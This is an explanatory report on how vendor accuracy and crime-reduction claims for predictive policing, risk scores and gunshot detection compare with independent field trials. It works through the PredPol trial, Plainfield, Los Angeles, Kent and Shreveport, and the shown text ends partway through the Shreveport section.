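# Vendor claims for deployed AI and what independent field trials found

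## What did vendors promise, and what counts as an independent field trial?

Since the late 1990s, police forces and courts, most of them in the United States, have bought products that forecast crime, score defendants for risk or detect gunfire. Vendors published figures on how accurate the products were and how much crime fell after a police force began using them. University researchers, government auditors and journalists later tested some of those figures, occasionally with randomized trials but more often by analyzing police and court records. RAND's *AI Taxonomy* (2026), sponsored by the Council on Criminal Justice, lists risk assessment, investigative analysis and supervision among the jobs that AI now supports. Some of the older products are AI only in a loose sense, because they rely mainly on a short statistical formula.

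### The products

Predictive policing software uses past data to forecast either where crime is likely or who is likely to commit it, a division also used in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024). According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, the term caught on in the late 2000s, when Los Angeles police chief William Bratton began working with federal officials on crime forecasts. Place-based products such as PredPol mark small boxes on a map for officers to patrol. Person-based systems produce scores or lists. Chicago's police, for example, scored residents from 0 to 500 on how likely they were to be involved in violence, as shooter or victim. Most of the systems in Upturn's US inventory, *Predictive Policing Systems*, forecast places.

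A risk score uses facts about a defendant, such as age and past arrests, to estimate the chance of a new arrest or a missed court date. Judges may see the score when they decide on bail or a sentence, and parole boards use similar scores. Researchers have argued most over COMPAS, a commercial product.

Gunshot detection relies on microphones spread across a neighborhood. The best-known system is ShotSpotter, from a company now called SoundThinking. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) describes how it works. The microphones pick up loud, sudden sounds, and a central computer service discards those that are clearly not gunfire and triangulates a location. An employee then listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave, and either alerts the police or dismisses the sound, ideally within 60 seconds of the shot. Cities are therefore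 buying both software and human review, and a test of the alerts measures the combined performance of the two.

### Three levels of claim

Claims about these products come at three levels. Output accuracy is how often the forecast, score or alert is right. Operational effect is what the product changes in staff's work, such as response times, arrests or judges' decisions. The final outcome is the result the product is meant to achieve, such as fewer shootings or fewer crimes by released defendants.

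Vendors have made claims at every level, sometimes in one document. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a rebuttal to an activist group, puts ShotSpotter's accuracy at 97 percent and cites police responses almost five minutes faster in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and a 30 percent fall in gun assaults in parts of St. Louis County. Yet the company answers the charge that ShotSpotter does not reduce gun violence with "Wrong expectation", arguing that no single tool can. It is hard to see what result would count against the product on those terms, since the company credits it with a fall in assaults but does not treat the lack of one as a failure. The company's current website, *Gunshot Detection Technology*, gives three headline figures, none of which is a count of shootings: 35 percent more precise locations, 30 percent faster ambulance response and 78 percent more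 shell casings recovered.

Success at one level does not establish success at the next. A correct alert changes little if everyone has left before officers arrive. Officers who arrive faster may collect casings but arrest nobody, and more arrests may not reduce shootings if people who shoot do not expect to be caught. A correct forecast can also be useless because it is obvious. R Street reports that police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, concluded that they learned little from their software that they did not already know. Success at a later level does not reliably show that the earlier steps worked, either. If burglaries fall after officers start patrolling the boxes on a map, the patrols themselves may have caused the drop, and a map that an analyst drew by hand might have worked as well.

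A pilot in Durham, North Carolina, shows that results can differ widely from one level to another. The Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024) summarizes Duke University researchers' evaluation of twelve months of ShotSpotter there. Of the 52 incidents in which someone was wounded or killed, the system sent alerts for 26, and people called 911 about 50. The median police response to 911 notifications became 1.2 minutes faster than in the rest of the city, and the additional alerts led to arrests in seven more incidents. The researchers could not determine whether the system had any effect on gun violence.

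Medicine has had a version of this ladder for decades. Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury's model for diagnostic tests has six levels, from technical performance up to the effect on society. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, they stressed that each level is necessary and none is sufficient alone. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe. By March 2023, 66 percent had at least one peer-reviewed paper, but only 31 percent had evidence of anything beyond technical performance or accuracy. Evidence on outcomes is therefore thin in medicine as well as in police purchasing, even though European law requires makers of medical devices to produce clinical evidence.

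### What "accurate" can mean

Four measures matter for output accuracy. The base rate is how common an event is. Precision is the share of alerts or predictions that are correct, and the detection rate is the share of real events that the system catches. AUC applies to scores.

A single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose microphones pick up 10,000 loud sounds in a month and 100 of them are gunshots, a base rate of 1 percent. A detector correctly classifies 95 percent of the gunshots and 95 percent of the other noises.

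| | Gunshots | Other noises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 sounds, or 95 percent, and its detection rate is also 95 percent. But police receive 590 alerts and only 95 of them are gunfire, so precision is 16 percent and about five alerts in six are false. The 5 percent error rate applies to a very large pile of harmless noises. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f* (the share of harmless noises that set off an alert),

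precision = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If half the sounds were gunshots, the same detector would have a precision of 95 percent. A broken detector that never sent an alert would miss every gunshot but still classify 99 percent of the sounds in the table correctly.

Real neighborhoods have many harmless noises. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, lists traffic and construction equipment among the known triggers of false alerts. The table is not an estimate for ShotSpotter, whose 97 percent figure comes from a different calculation based on the errors that customers report. But the same arithmetic applies to courts and crime forecasts. When few defendants go on to commit a violent crime, even a fairly good score will label many people "high risk" who never commit one.

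AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a score ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two people who reoffended scored 8 and 4, and three who did not scored 5, 3 and 2, there are six possible pairs. The reoffender has the higher score in every pair except 4 against 5, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged because only their order counts. A judge therefore can't conclude from a high AUC that a score of 8 means any particular chance of reoffending, or that most people with an 8 will reoffend.

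Any of these figures also needs a comparator, which is whatever the product is tested against, such as a human analyst, a simple map of past crimes, or no tool. Upturn found that vendors rarely supplied one. One company, which Upturn does not name, claimed to "predict more than twice as much crime" in every city it had looked at, but did not disclose what it was comparing its product with.

### Kinds of evidence

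Criminologists have a scale for how well a study can show that a program caused a change. The British research center What Works Growth describes its version in *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*, where level 1 is a simple before-and-after comparison and level 5 is a randomized trial. Evidence on police and court products comes mainly in five kinds. Two of these, validation on past data and audits of records, do not really belong on the scale because they measure accuracy or use, not causal effects. All five can still be roughly ranked by how much they reveal about how a product works in practice.

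Before-and-after figures rank lowest as evidence. Police Magazine's *PredPol Rolls Out Crime Prediction Technology* (2013), for example, reported that burglaries and auto thefts fell 12 to 25 percent in Los Angeles and Santa Cruz after those cities adopted PredPol. Such figures show that crime fell, but not why. A city is also more likely to buy software after a bad year, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whether or not the city buys anything.

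To validate a model on past data, researchers hide the most recent records from it, have it forecast them, and count the correct forecasts. This tests output accuracy well and costs little because it requires no patrols, but without patrols it cannot show an operational effect or a final outcome. Faults in the records also affect the results. Police data show where officers have looked for crime, as R Street points out, so a model can do well by forecasting police activity rather than crime.

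Audits of records examine a product in real use. Chicago's inspector general took 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts and looked up what officers had reported afterwards. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent, according to the Minneapolis auditor's summary. Alerts are called confirmed if police found evidence of gunfire and unconfirmed if they did not. An unconfirmed alert may still be correct, because, as SoundThinking replied, a shooter may pick up the casings and witnesses may leave before officers arrive. More than 8,000 of the alerts had no recorded outcome. An audit can show how often police recorded evidence of a gun crime after an alert, but not how many alerts were correct or what police would have found without the system.

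Comparison with matched places ranks at about level 3. Researchers track crime in places that have the product and in similar places that do not, and credit the product with the difference between the two changes. Some construct a synthetic control, a weighted mix of places without the product whose earlier crime figures closely follow those of the place that has it. Both methods assume that crime in the two would have kept moving together without the product, which nobody can check directly. That assumption is least likely to hold when police chose the places because they were violent. SoundThinking says historical crime data guide where its ShotSpotter sensors go, "with some influence of elected officials".

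In a randomized trial, chance decides which districts, shifts or defendants get the product, so nothing else should differ systematically between the groups. Such a trial gives the best evidence that a product caused a change, but it can still mislead, for example when it has low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* (Sherman and Strang, 2009) describes a 1974 experiment on police patrols in Kansas City. Robbery differed substantially with the amount of patrol, but the experiment covered only 15 patrol beats, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. For almost two decades, people took the study as proof that patrol did nothing. A later trial with 110 crime hot spots, which Sherman helped to run, reached the opposite conclusion.

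A null result in the field is also ambiguous. The health researcher Brian Flay distinguished tests under ideal conditions from tests under real-world conditions. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* explains that without an earlier test under ideal conditions, no one can tell whether the treatment or its delivery failed. Similarly, a trial of police software can fail because the forecasts were poor or because officers ignored them. The buyer may not care which, since the money is spent either way, but a researcher should. Hope (2005), in *Pretend It Doesn't Work*, objected to the ranking itself, arguing that the Maryland scale is biased when applied to measures aimed at whole communities. Gunshot detection is such a measure, and a city seldom has enough neighborhoods to randomize.

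Strictly defined, a field trial tests a product in real use, by real staff, against a stated alternative. Matched comparisons and randomized trials can meet that definition, but audits without a comparator and validation on past data do not. Good field trials are rare even for the most debated products. R Street cites a 2024 review of place-based crime forecasting that screened 161 studies and found six that were randomized, took place in the field and accounted for crime moving elsewhere.

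### Degrees of independence

An evaluation is independent if its authors neither sell the product nor depend on the seller for money, data or permission to publish. Few studies meet all of these conditions, so it is more useful to ask how far a given study falls short.

The least independent trials are those that founders run on their own product, as in a 2015 study of PredPol in which several authors held a financial stake. Audits that a vendor commissions are slightly more independent. SoundThinking hired Edgeworth Economics and supplied the data, and SoundThinking's staff had already decided which customer complaints counted as errors. Edgeworth checked the calculations and tested how sensitive they were to uneven reporting. The next group is academics with some tie to the seller or the user. New York University's Policing Project, whose St. Louis County study SoundThinking cites as independent,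 had carried out a privacy audit in 2019 at ShotSpotter's request, as the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* notes. That tie does not make the St. Louis County result wrong, but a reader would want to know about it. City auditors are further removed from the vendor, though they work for the government that signed the contract. Publicly funded outside teams are the most independent, such as the RAND researchers who evaluated forecasting programs in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, with federal support.

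Vendors use the word "independent" more loosely. SoundThinking's list of independent research includes a product review by a trade publisher, a commentary by a Manhattan Institute fellow, and a paper co-written by an employee of the Columbia, South Carolina, police.

Researchers disagree about how much an evaluator's independence matters. Studies in which a program's developers take part tend to report larger effects, and Sherman and Strang describe two possible explanations. The cynical one is that developers skew the analysis, and the "high fidelity" one is that they make sure staff run the program properly, so it really does work better. They add that outsiders have motives too, since a negative finding about a popular program attracts attention, and an evaluator who wants another grant may please the agency that pays. In their own field, meetings between offenders and victims, eight trials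 analyzed by independent evaluators showed more benefit than four analyzed by the developers. Sherman and Strang had been developers themselves, so they had a stake in the argument, but their point about motives seems right.

Their account also suggests that outsiders can't easily check whether a trial was independent. During the British trials, Sherman commented on the evaluators' draft and recommended a further analysis. The lead evaluator added it, and the result favored the program. Such details, according to their account, are almost never published. Antonissen and colleagues judged 45 percent of the newer radiology papers independent of the vendor, but they had to rely on author lists, funding statements and disclosures, which would not have revealed an exchange like Sherman's.

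Some of the tools that researchers tested had no vendor. Shreveport's police department built its own forecasting model. According to Upturn, Chicago's list of people at risk grew out of academic work. A charitable foundation set up by John and Laura Arnold developed the Public Safety Assessment, a score that many American courts use before trial. RAND found no meaningful drop in property crime in Shreveport, but that result reflects the department's own model and what officers did with it. It is weak evidence about PredPol, which RAND did not test there.

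## Did PredPol's forecasts predict and reduce crime?

PredPol is one of the few police products to have gone through a randomized trial, which its founders helped to run. The company also advertised much weaker evidence. In *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial*, a study for London's Metropolitan Police Service, Bryant, Azhar and colleagues (2015) quote what they call a typical company claim that violent crime fell 21 percent from the same period a year earlier, property crime fell 28 percent and residential burglaries fell 50 percent. These figures compare crime only with past levels, as do the falls that Police Magazine reported from Los Angeles and Santa Cruz. Recorded crime can also understate any benefit because, as Bryant and colleagues point out, officers who go to a high-crime block may detect more offenses there, which would raise the police figures.

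Los Angeles police first used PredPol in 2011, in the Foothill division. A before-and-after crime figure from Foothill's first months is especially hard to interpret because the randomized trial was already under way. From November 2011 to April 2012, officers there carried the software's map on some days and a crime analyst's map on others, so any fall in crime that winter happened while both maps were in use.

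### How the model works

Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, published both the trial and the model in 2015. The model is an "epidemic-type aftershock sequence", a kind of formula that seismologists use for earthquakes. A large earthquake makes further ones nearby more likely for a while, and burglaries and car crimes follow a similar pattern. The software divides a police division into boxes 150 meters on a side and calculates an expected crime rate for each one:

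λ(t) = μ + Σ θω*e*^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the crime rate in the box at time t, and μ is a constant background rate that reflects how much crime the box had over the past year. The sum runs over the times tᵢ of all earlier crimes in the box. A new crime raises the rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. The increase adds up to θ over all future time, so θ is the average number of follow-on crimes each crime sets off.

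Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or one every 50 days, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1 per day. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) Just after a burglary, the rate doubles to 0.04. A week later it is about 0.03, and after a month it is almost back to 0.02. A neighboring box with a background rate of 0.05 would rank higher the whole time, even if it had no recent crimes.

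Nobody can see which crimes are "aftershocks", so the software has to estimate the three quantities iteratively. It starts from a guess and calculates, for every past crime, the probability that it belonged to the background and the probability that each earlier crime triggered it. It then uses those probabilities to recalculate μ, θ and ω, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. In the trial it did this at 4 a.m. every day with the previous 365 days of crime reports. Supervisors printed a map of the 20 boxes with the highest rates and handed it out at roll call.

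PredPol's marketers overstated how much the product differed from software that maps past crime, which they called "a kind of 'rear view mirror' policing" in a passage that openDemocracy quotes. The model in the trial used only past crime reports, and its map changed little from day to day. In Los Angeles's Southwest division, 97 percent of its boxes reappeared the next day and 62 percent were still there after 30 days, compared with 27 percent and 3 percent of the analyst's boxes. So in practice the software mostly marked places with long-standing crime problems, and the aftershock part of the formula seems to have made modest adjustments.

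### Did the forecasts beat a crime analyst?

Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy with three silent tests, in which forecasts were scored but no officer acted on them. Two ran for 58 days in early 2013 in Maidstone and Sevenoaks, in Kent, England, where an analyst and the software each chose 20 boxes per shift. The third was in Southwest, where officers received only one of the two maps each day, so the other could serve as a silent forecast. A forecast counted as correct only if a crime of a listed type happened inside the box during the shift.

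| Area | Crimes inside the software's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes | Expected from random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 0.1% |
| Southwest | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 1.0% |

The software beat the analyst in all three places, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. This is the best-supported result in the paper, though some of the margins are thin. Mohler and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the software's favor, and Maidstone's result would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-tailed test. The software also needed no analyst to make its map, while the Los Angeles analysts each spent one and a half to two hours a day on theirs, so a department could reasonably pay for software that only matched them.

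The software's lead over the analysts is less impressive if the analysts were poor forecasters, and the Southwest analyst was a weak comparator. Los Angeles analysts concentrated on small clusters of very recent crimes. A map based only on crime counts from the past seven days would have predicted 2.9 percent of Southwest's crimes, compared with the analyst's 2.1 percent, although chance could explain the difference. Depending on the area, between 8 and 19 percent of the analysts' boxes had no crime during the experiment. The software also beat the seven-day map. A harder test would have compared it with a map of the boxes with the most crimes over the past year, which is close to what the model's background rate measures. The paper doesn't include that comparison for these divisions, though it cites earlier tests on past data in which statistical models outperformed hot-spot maps.

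The same results can sound very different depending on the measure. The Independent reported that officers in Kent found the software "60 per cent more likely" than analysts to predict where crime occurred. In the two Kent silent tests combined, 8.3 percent of crimes occurred in the software's boxes and 5.5 percent in the analyst's, so each set missed more than nine crimes in ten.

The predictive accuracy index divides the share of crimes caught by the share of land inside the boxes. Maidstone scored 85 and Southwest 3.5, but much of the difference comes from Maidstone's countryside. Maidstone covers 393 square kilometers and Southwest 34, so the same 20 boxes are a much smaller share of Maidstone's land. Bryant and colleagues warn that a company could raise its index by drawing the outer boundary around empty space. They also list an article on a 90-day deployment in Atlanta, co-written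 by PredPol's two founders, that gave an index of 24 but not the share of crimes caught. Without that share, or the area of the boxes and the city, a reader can't tell whether 24 is good.

### The field trial and the 7.4 percent

The field trial covered three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an analyst and the software separately produced maps, and one was then chosen at random for officers to carry for the next 24 hours. The maps looked identical apart from the position of the boxes, and neither officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Supervisors told officers to "get in the box" when they had time to spare and left the tactics to them. After the researchers dropped the days when an analyst was absent, 510 days remained, 249 with the software's map and 261 with the analyst's.

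This design is strong because it tests the product in real use against a stated alternative, the same officers work under both conditions, and nobody can try harder on the days that use the software. A simple analysis would compare crime on the two kinds of day, but the headline result came from a different analysis.

Mohler and colleagues fitted a separate line for each kind of map, relating the number of crimes in a division on a given day to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On the software's days, each additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average patrol level of 31 minutes per box per day, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4 percent of the roughly 58 the line predicts with no patrol in the boxes. The line for the analyst's days was flatter and not statistically significant. The researchers used the software's line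 to project savings of $17 million a year across Los Angeles.

The 7.4 percent figure compares patrolling the boxes with not patrolling them, which is not a comparison between the trial's two conditions. It does not measure the gain from replacing an analyst with software. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of program ratings, rates the model "Promising" and mistakenly presents the figure as a statistically significant improvement over patrols based on the analyst's map, a difference the paper never tests.

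Of the seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded PredPol, three sat on its advisory board, and two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police, which took part in the study. They disclosed their ties to the company, and public research agencies helped fund the work. They also published their counts in enough detail for others to check the headline result, which vendors rarely do.

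### Does the headline hold up?

The trial randomized which map officers carried, but not how long they stayed in the boxes. Officers went to the boxes when they had no calls to answer, and days with more crime tend to bring more calls, which leaves less time for patrol. Crime and patrol minutes would then move in opposite directions even if the patrols deterred nobody. Mohler and colleagues themselves suggest that incoming calls determined how long officers could stay. Patrol time also rose over the months in Foothill and Southwest. Because the regression does not adjust for the date, any fall in crime over the same months for other reasons would look like an effect of the patrols.

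The difference between the two lines is too uncertain to show much about the software, even if busy days affect both maps equally and so don't explain it. Per 10,000 minutes of patrol, the change was −9.78 crimes with the software's map (standard error 4.27) and −4.66 with the analyst's (standard error 5.13). Only the first slope is statistically significant, but that doesn't make the two significantly different from each other. The gap between them is 5.12, with a standard error of √(4.27² + 5.13²), or about 6.7. It is therefore only about 0.8 standard errors, when researchers usually ask for two. This is a new calculation from the published slopes, and it treats the two estimates as independent.

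PredPol founders Brantingham and Mohler, writing with Valasik in the 2018 article *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, later put the two reductions at 7.4 and 3.5 percent and acknowledged that the data were too imprecise to conclude that the first was larger. Yet in the introduction they cite the trial as evidence that algorithms "double the amount of crime prevented".

Comparing crimes per day under each randomly assigned map avoids the problem with patrol minutes. The paper does not report this comparison, but its tables contain the counts needed for it.

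| Division | Software's map: crimes / days | Per day | Analyst's map: crimes / days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 346 / 62 | 5.58 | 347 / 62 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 611 / 70 | 8.73 | 732 / 82 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 981 / 117 | 8.38 | 986 / 117 | 8.43 |

The daily rates are this report's own calculations. For the analyst's days in Southwest, the last row uses 986 crimes, a figure from the paper's silent-test table, which covers the software's unused forecasts for the same days and seems to leave out no shifts. The paper's table of deployed forecasts lists only 936 because it leaves out shifts when the analyst drew fewer than 20 boxes. Using 936 would make the software's days look worse than the analyst's, but only because some of the analyst's shifts are missing.

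Across the three divisions, crime on days when officers used the software's map was about 1 percent lower than the rates on the analyst's days would predict. If crimes occur independently, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the trial doesn't show whether the software's map reduced crime more than the analyst's. If the software's map truly reduced crime by 7.4 percent and the analyst's by 3.5 percent, crime should have been about 4 percent lower on the software's days. A trial of this size had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting that difference, and would have needed about five times as many days to have a good chance. As the authors note, spillover between days could also have hidden a benefit, since a patrol on Monday may still deter someone on Tuesday, when officers carry the other map.

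The Southwest results show more directly whether the patrols worked. The software's boxes had 46 crimes on the analyst's days, when officers were not told to visit them, and 38 on the software's days, when the boxes were on officers' maps. The days were assigned at random, so the comparison is fair, and the drop is consistent with the patrols working. But ordinary variation could easily produce a difference of eight crimes in 117 days. The analyst's boxes had 20 crimes when they were not on officers' maps and 21 when they were.

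By comparison, the headline figure of 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division looks very large. If Southwest is typical, a drop of that size would require patrols to prevent about eight crimes outside the boxes for every one inside. Some effect outside the boxes is plausible, since earlier experiments found that patrolling a hot spot also reduces crime on nearby streets, and Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees an officer may avoid committing crimes for hours. But eight to one is hard to believe without direct evidence, and busy days, when officers patrolled less, are a simpler explanation.

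The software changed where officers made arrests. Brantingham and colleagues found roughly twice as many arrests inside its boxes as inside the analyst's, mostly in line with the larger number of crimes there. Total arrests in the divisions stayed about the same or fell slightly, and the researchers detected no difference in the racial makeup of those arrested. Because both maps sent police to high-crime places, the study can't show how either way of aiming patrols compares with ordinary policing.

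### Plainfield: how often was a box right?

The best-known independent test is The Markup's 2023 article *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, which examined forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. PredPol had by then renamed itself Geolitica and was about to close. The reporters did not need the company's cooperation because they had found the forecasts on an unprotected server and obtained crime reports and patrol records from the police.

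The software made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield between February 25 and December 18, 2018, each specifying a type of crime, a box about 500 feet on a side and a police shift. The reporters removed the 129 that officers had visited, in case a patrol had prevented the crime, and checked the other 23,631 against reported crimes. Type, place and shift all had to match, although the reporters enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5 percent, matched a reported crime. The rate was 0.6 percent for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1 percent for burglary.

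Those figures are correct, but they make the model look worse than it was. During those months, Plainfield recorded 336 crimes of the types the software forecast, a little over one a day, while the software made 80 predictions a day. Even if each crime had matched a different prediction, the success rate would have been 336 ÷ 23,760, or about 1.4 percent. (Overlapping boxes could push it slightly higher, because two predictions can match the same crime.) The success rate measures precision, which is bound to be low when events are rare and alerts are many, as with the gunshot detector earlier. A map with 20 predictions a day would probably have had a higher success rate but matched fewer crimes.

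The detection rate is more informative. The Markup found that the software correctly predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10 percent. That is about the same as its 9.8 percent in Maidstone, which Mohler and colleagues presented as a success, though the places, crimes and boxes differ too much for a close comparison. Whether 10 percent is good depends on how much of Plainfield the boxes covered and how many crimes a simpler map would have predicted. The Markup calls the forecasts slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but its published method doesn't compare them with random boxes or a hot-spot map. It did find that 18 percent of predictions coincided with a reported crime of some kind, so many boxes were evidently in places with crime, even when the predicted type was wrong.

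A low success rate matters less if patrols are meant to deter crime rather than catch offenders. An officer with 20 spare minutes may be more useful in a box with a 0.6 percent chance of a robbery or assault than on the next street. The case against the software is stronger if officers could have found such places themselves. The Markup quotes Ana Lalley, police chief of Elgin, Illinois, who wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from training and experience. When her department complained, the company warned that the product might not work well in places with little crime, which may also apply to Plainfield. The criminologist David Weisburd told the reporters that sending officers to the wrong place can also harm the people they meet there.

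Plainfield's police hardly used the forecasts. They paid $20,500 for the first year and had a contract for a second at $15,500. Captain David Guarino said of the software, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." Officials described even the 129 visits as coincidences, because officers drive all over a small city. Plainfield is therefore a fairly clean test of the forecasts' accuracy, since they led to almost no patrols, but it can't show whether patrolling the boxes would have reduced crime. Geolitica's website carried praise from a retired Plainfield sergeant, who wrote that a robbery had happened 10 feet from a prediction and that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. Guarino did not recognize the incident.

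### Los Angeles and Kent in ordinary use

Los Angeles used PredPol far more than Plainfield did and still could not tell whether it worked. The *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, reports that officers spent 28,264 hours in PredPol boxes in 2018 by one set of records. That was up 41 percent from 2017, while vehicle crime fell 3 percent. A second set of records gave very different hours. In the Devonshire area, one system recorded 3,877 hours and the other 901, and in Harbor the figures were 9 and 373. The inspector general's staff gave up on any closer analysis of patrol time and crime.

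An analysis of vehicle location data covered every visit logged in January 2019. About 74 percent of the 24,247 visits lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted 30 seconds or less, so officers were mostly driving through. The two boxes with the most logged time both contained police facilities. Some long visits seemed to be errors, including several of more than ten hours when the officers' own logs showed they were elsewhere.

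Officers spent much less time in the predicted boxes than they had during the trial. The January total of 1,293 hours is about two hours a day for each of the city's 21 areas, while officers in the trial logged about ten hours a day per division on days that used the software's forecasts. Part of the gap may come from how the police measured time, because officers in the trial logged themselves in and out of boxes, and the inspector general notes that forgotten log-outs inflate such records. Even if the trial's estimated relationship between patrol time and crime is correct, January's patrol level would reduce crime by only about 1.4 percent, which is too little to distinguish from the normal variation in car crime. By 2019 Los Angeles was also using ten years of data instead of one and forecasting only vehicle crimes, so the 2015 results did not strictly apply to the forecasts officers were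 using.

The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the conflicting records made it difficult to judge PredPol's effect on crime. Eight years after the first deployment, the department had no reliable count of how much its officers used the forecasts, so it couldn't have measured the forecasts' effect. The company was supplying the software free at the time. Seven months after the review, police leaders announced changes to the program (Los Angeles Times, 2019), and the department later stopped using it.

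Police in Kent also tried the software, for four months in one part of the county, and street violence there fell 6 percent. They extended it to the whole county in April 2013, and recorded crime rose during the first year, according to the BBC's *Kent crime up despite new 'predictive policing' tool*. But an inspection had found that the force properly recorded only 90 percent of crimes, and the force then raised that share to 96 percent. This change alone would increase recorded crime by almost 7 percent, even if actual crime stayed the same. The police inspectorate's *Kent PEEL 2014* (HMICFRS, 2014) also attributed Kent's unusually large increases over four years mainly to better recording. Because changes in recording can move the figures by more than the claimed benefit, neither the earlier fall nor the later rise shows whether the software reduced crime.

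According to Kent's own account, reported by the BBC, some officers did not understand the software, others had no time for it, and fewer reached the boxes than the force had hoped. Managers then cut the number of boxes and increased the patrol hours in each. Bryant and colleagues calculated from police data that by the winter of 2014–15, patrols were averaging 30 minutes per box in a 12-hour shift, although the time varied widely between boxes. That is at least as much as in the Los Angeles trial, so Kent probably gave the product a fairer chance than Plainfield did or than Los Angeles was giving it by 2019. Kent's deputy chief constable described the early results as positive but gave no figures.

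The force let the contract lapse after about five years. By then the system cost £100,000 a year, and KentOnline reported that a review of its cost and overall effectiveness had contributed to the decision. In Times Local News' *Police drop computer programme that showed where to send patrols*, Superintendent John Phillips said that the system "did not predict crime" and had served as "a preventative tool". The silent tests suggest that the forecasts did predict a little crime, somewhat better than Kent's own analyst did. The evidence that they prevented any is much weaker.

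## What did outside researchers find when they tested predictive policing?

PredPol's founders helped run its trial, but most other field tests of crime forecasting had evaluators with no stake in the product. Those tests used other software, and two of them examined forecasts about people instead of places. Together, though, they show how much several kinds of forecasts have changed policing or crime. The 2024 review that R Street cites found few such tests. RAND describes its Shreveport study, which came out only in 2014, as the first published randomized trial of predictive policing.

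### Shreveport: forecasts against ordinary hot-spot maps

Shreveport's police built their own model with a federal grant. It divided each district into squares 400 feet on a side and estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each square over the next month. It used logistic regression, a standard way to calculate a probability from several facts. The seven inputs included recent property crimes, disorder calls, vandalism, juvenile arrests and whether people on probation or parole lived in the square. The map showed squares with a predicted chance of 40 to 60 percent in orange and those above 60 percent in red.

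In a test on past data, the colored squares contained 48 percent of property crimes. But the predicted probabilities were far too high. Only about 25 percent of red squares had a crime during the month, so a commander who took "60 percent" literally would have badly overestimated the risk. The model could still rank places usefully.

The trial ran from June to December 2012 in six of the city's 13 districts. Police staff grouped the districts by crime level, then drew lots to choose three that would use the forecasts and three similar ones that would not. Officers on overtime went to the colored squares in the forecast districts and to clusters of recent crimes on conventional maps in the others. Comparing the forecasts with conventional overtime patrols is a demanding test and the right one for a buyer, because Shreveport would have paid for overtime patrols either way.

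Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district where officers used the forecasts and by about 24 where they did not, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 crimes is roughly 5 percent of what the forecast districts would otherwise have had. Its standard error is 54 crimes, so the true effect could have been anything from a fall of more than a third to a rise of more than a quarter. RAND concludes at one point that the program "did not reduce property crime", but the data are too imprecise to show that. Elsewhere it writes, more accurately, that it found no statistical evidence of a reduction.

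RAND offers three possible explanations, the simplest of which is low statistical power. The trial had so few districts, and monthly crime counts varied so much, that it could reliably detect only a drop in crime of about 30 percent or more.

Poor implementation is another possible explanation. Commanders were supposed to meet monthly to agree on tactics, but they never did. Command 1, which ran two of the forecast districts, put two officers in each car, freed them from answering calls, and had them stop people for minor violations and ask about local property crime. In Command 2's single district, officers patrolled alone, answered calls, and concentrated on drugs and truancy. During the first four months, property crime in Command 1's districts fell 35 percent compared with their matched districts, a statistically significant drop, while Command 2 had no significant change.

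It is tempting to conclude that forecasts work when officers act on them energetically. The monthly figures do not fit that story well.

| Month (2012) | Command 1: patrol hours | Command 1: crimes per district relative to matched districts | Command 2: patrol hours | Command 2: crimes relative to matched district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 906 | −18.5 | 243 | +18 |
| July | 886 | −26.5 | 430 | +29 |
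| August | 883 | −21.5 | 261 | −1 |
| September | 364 | −27.0 | 46 | −12 |
| October | 367 | −11.0 | 51 | +14 |
| November | 394 | +20.0 | 52 | +12 |
| December | 263 | +30.5 | 88 | 0 |

*Each crime figure is the change from the same month of 2011, minus the change in the matched district or districts.*

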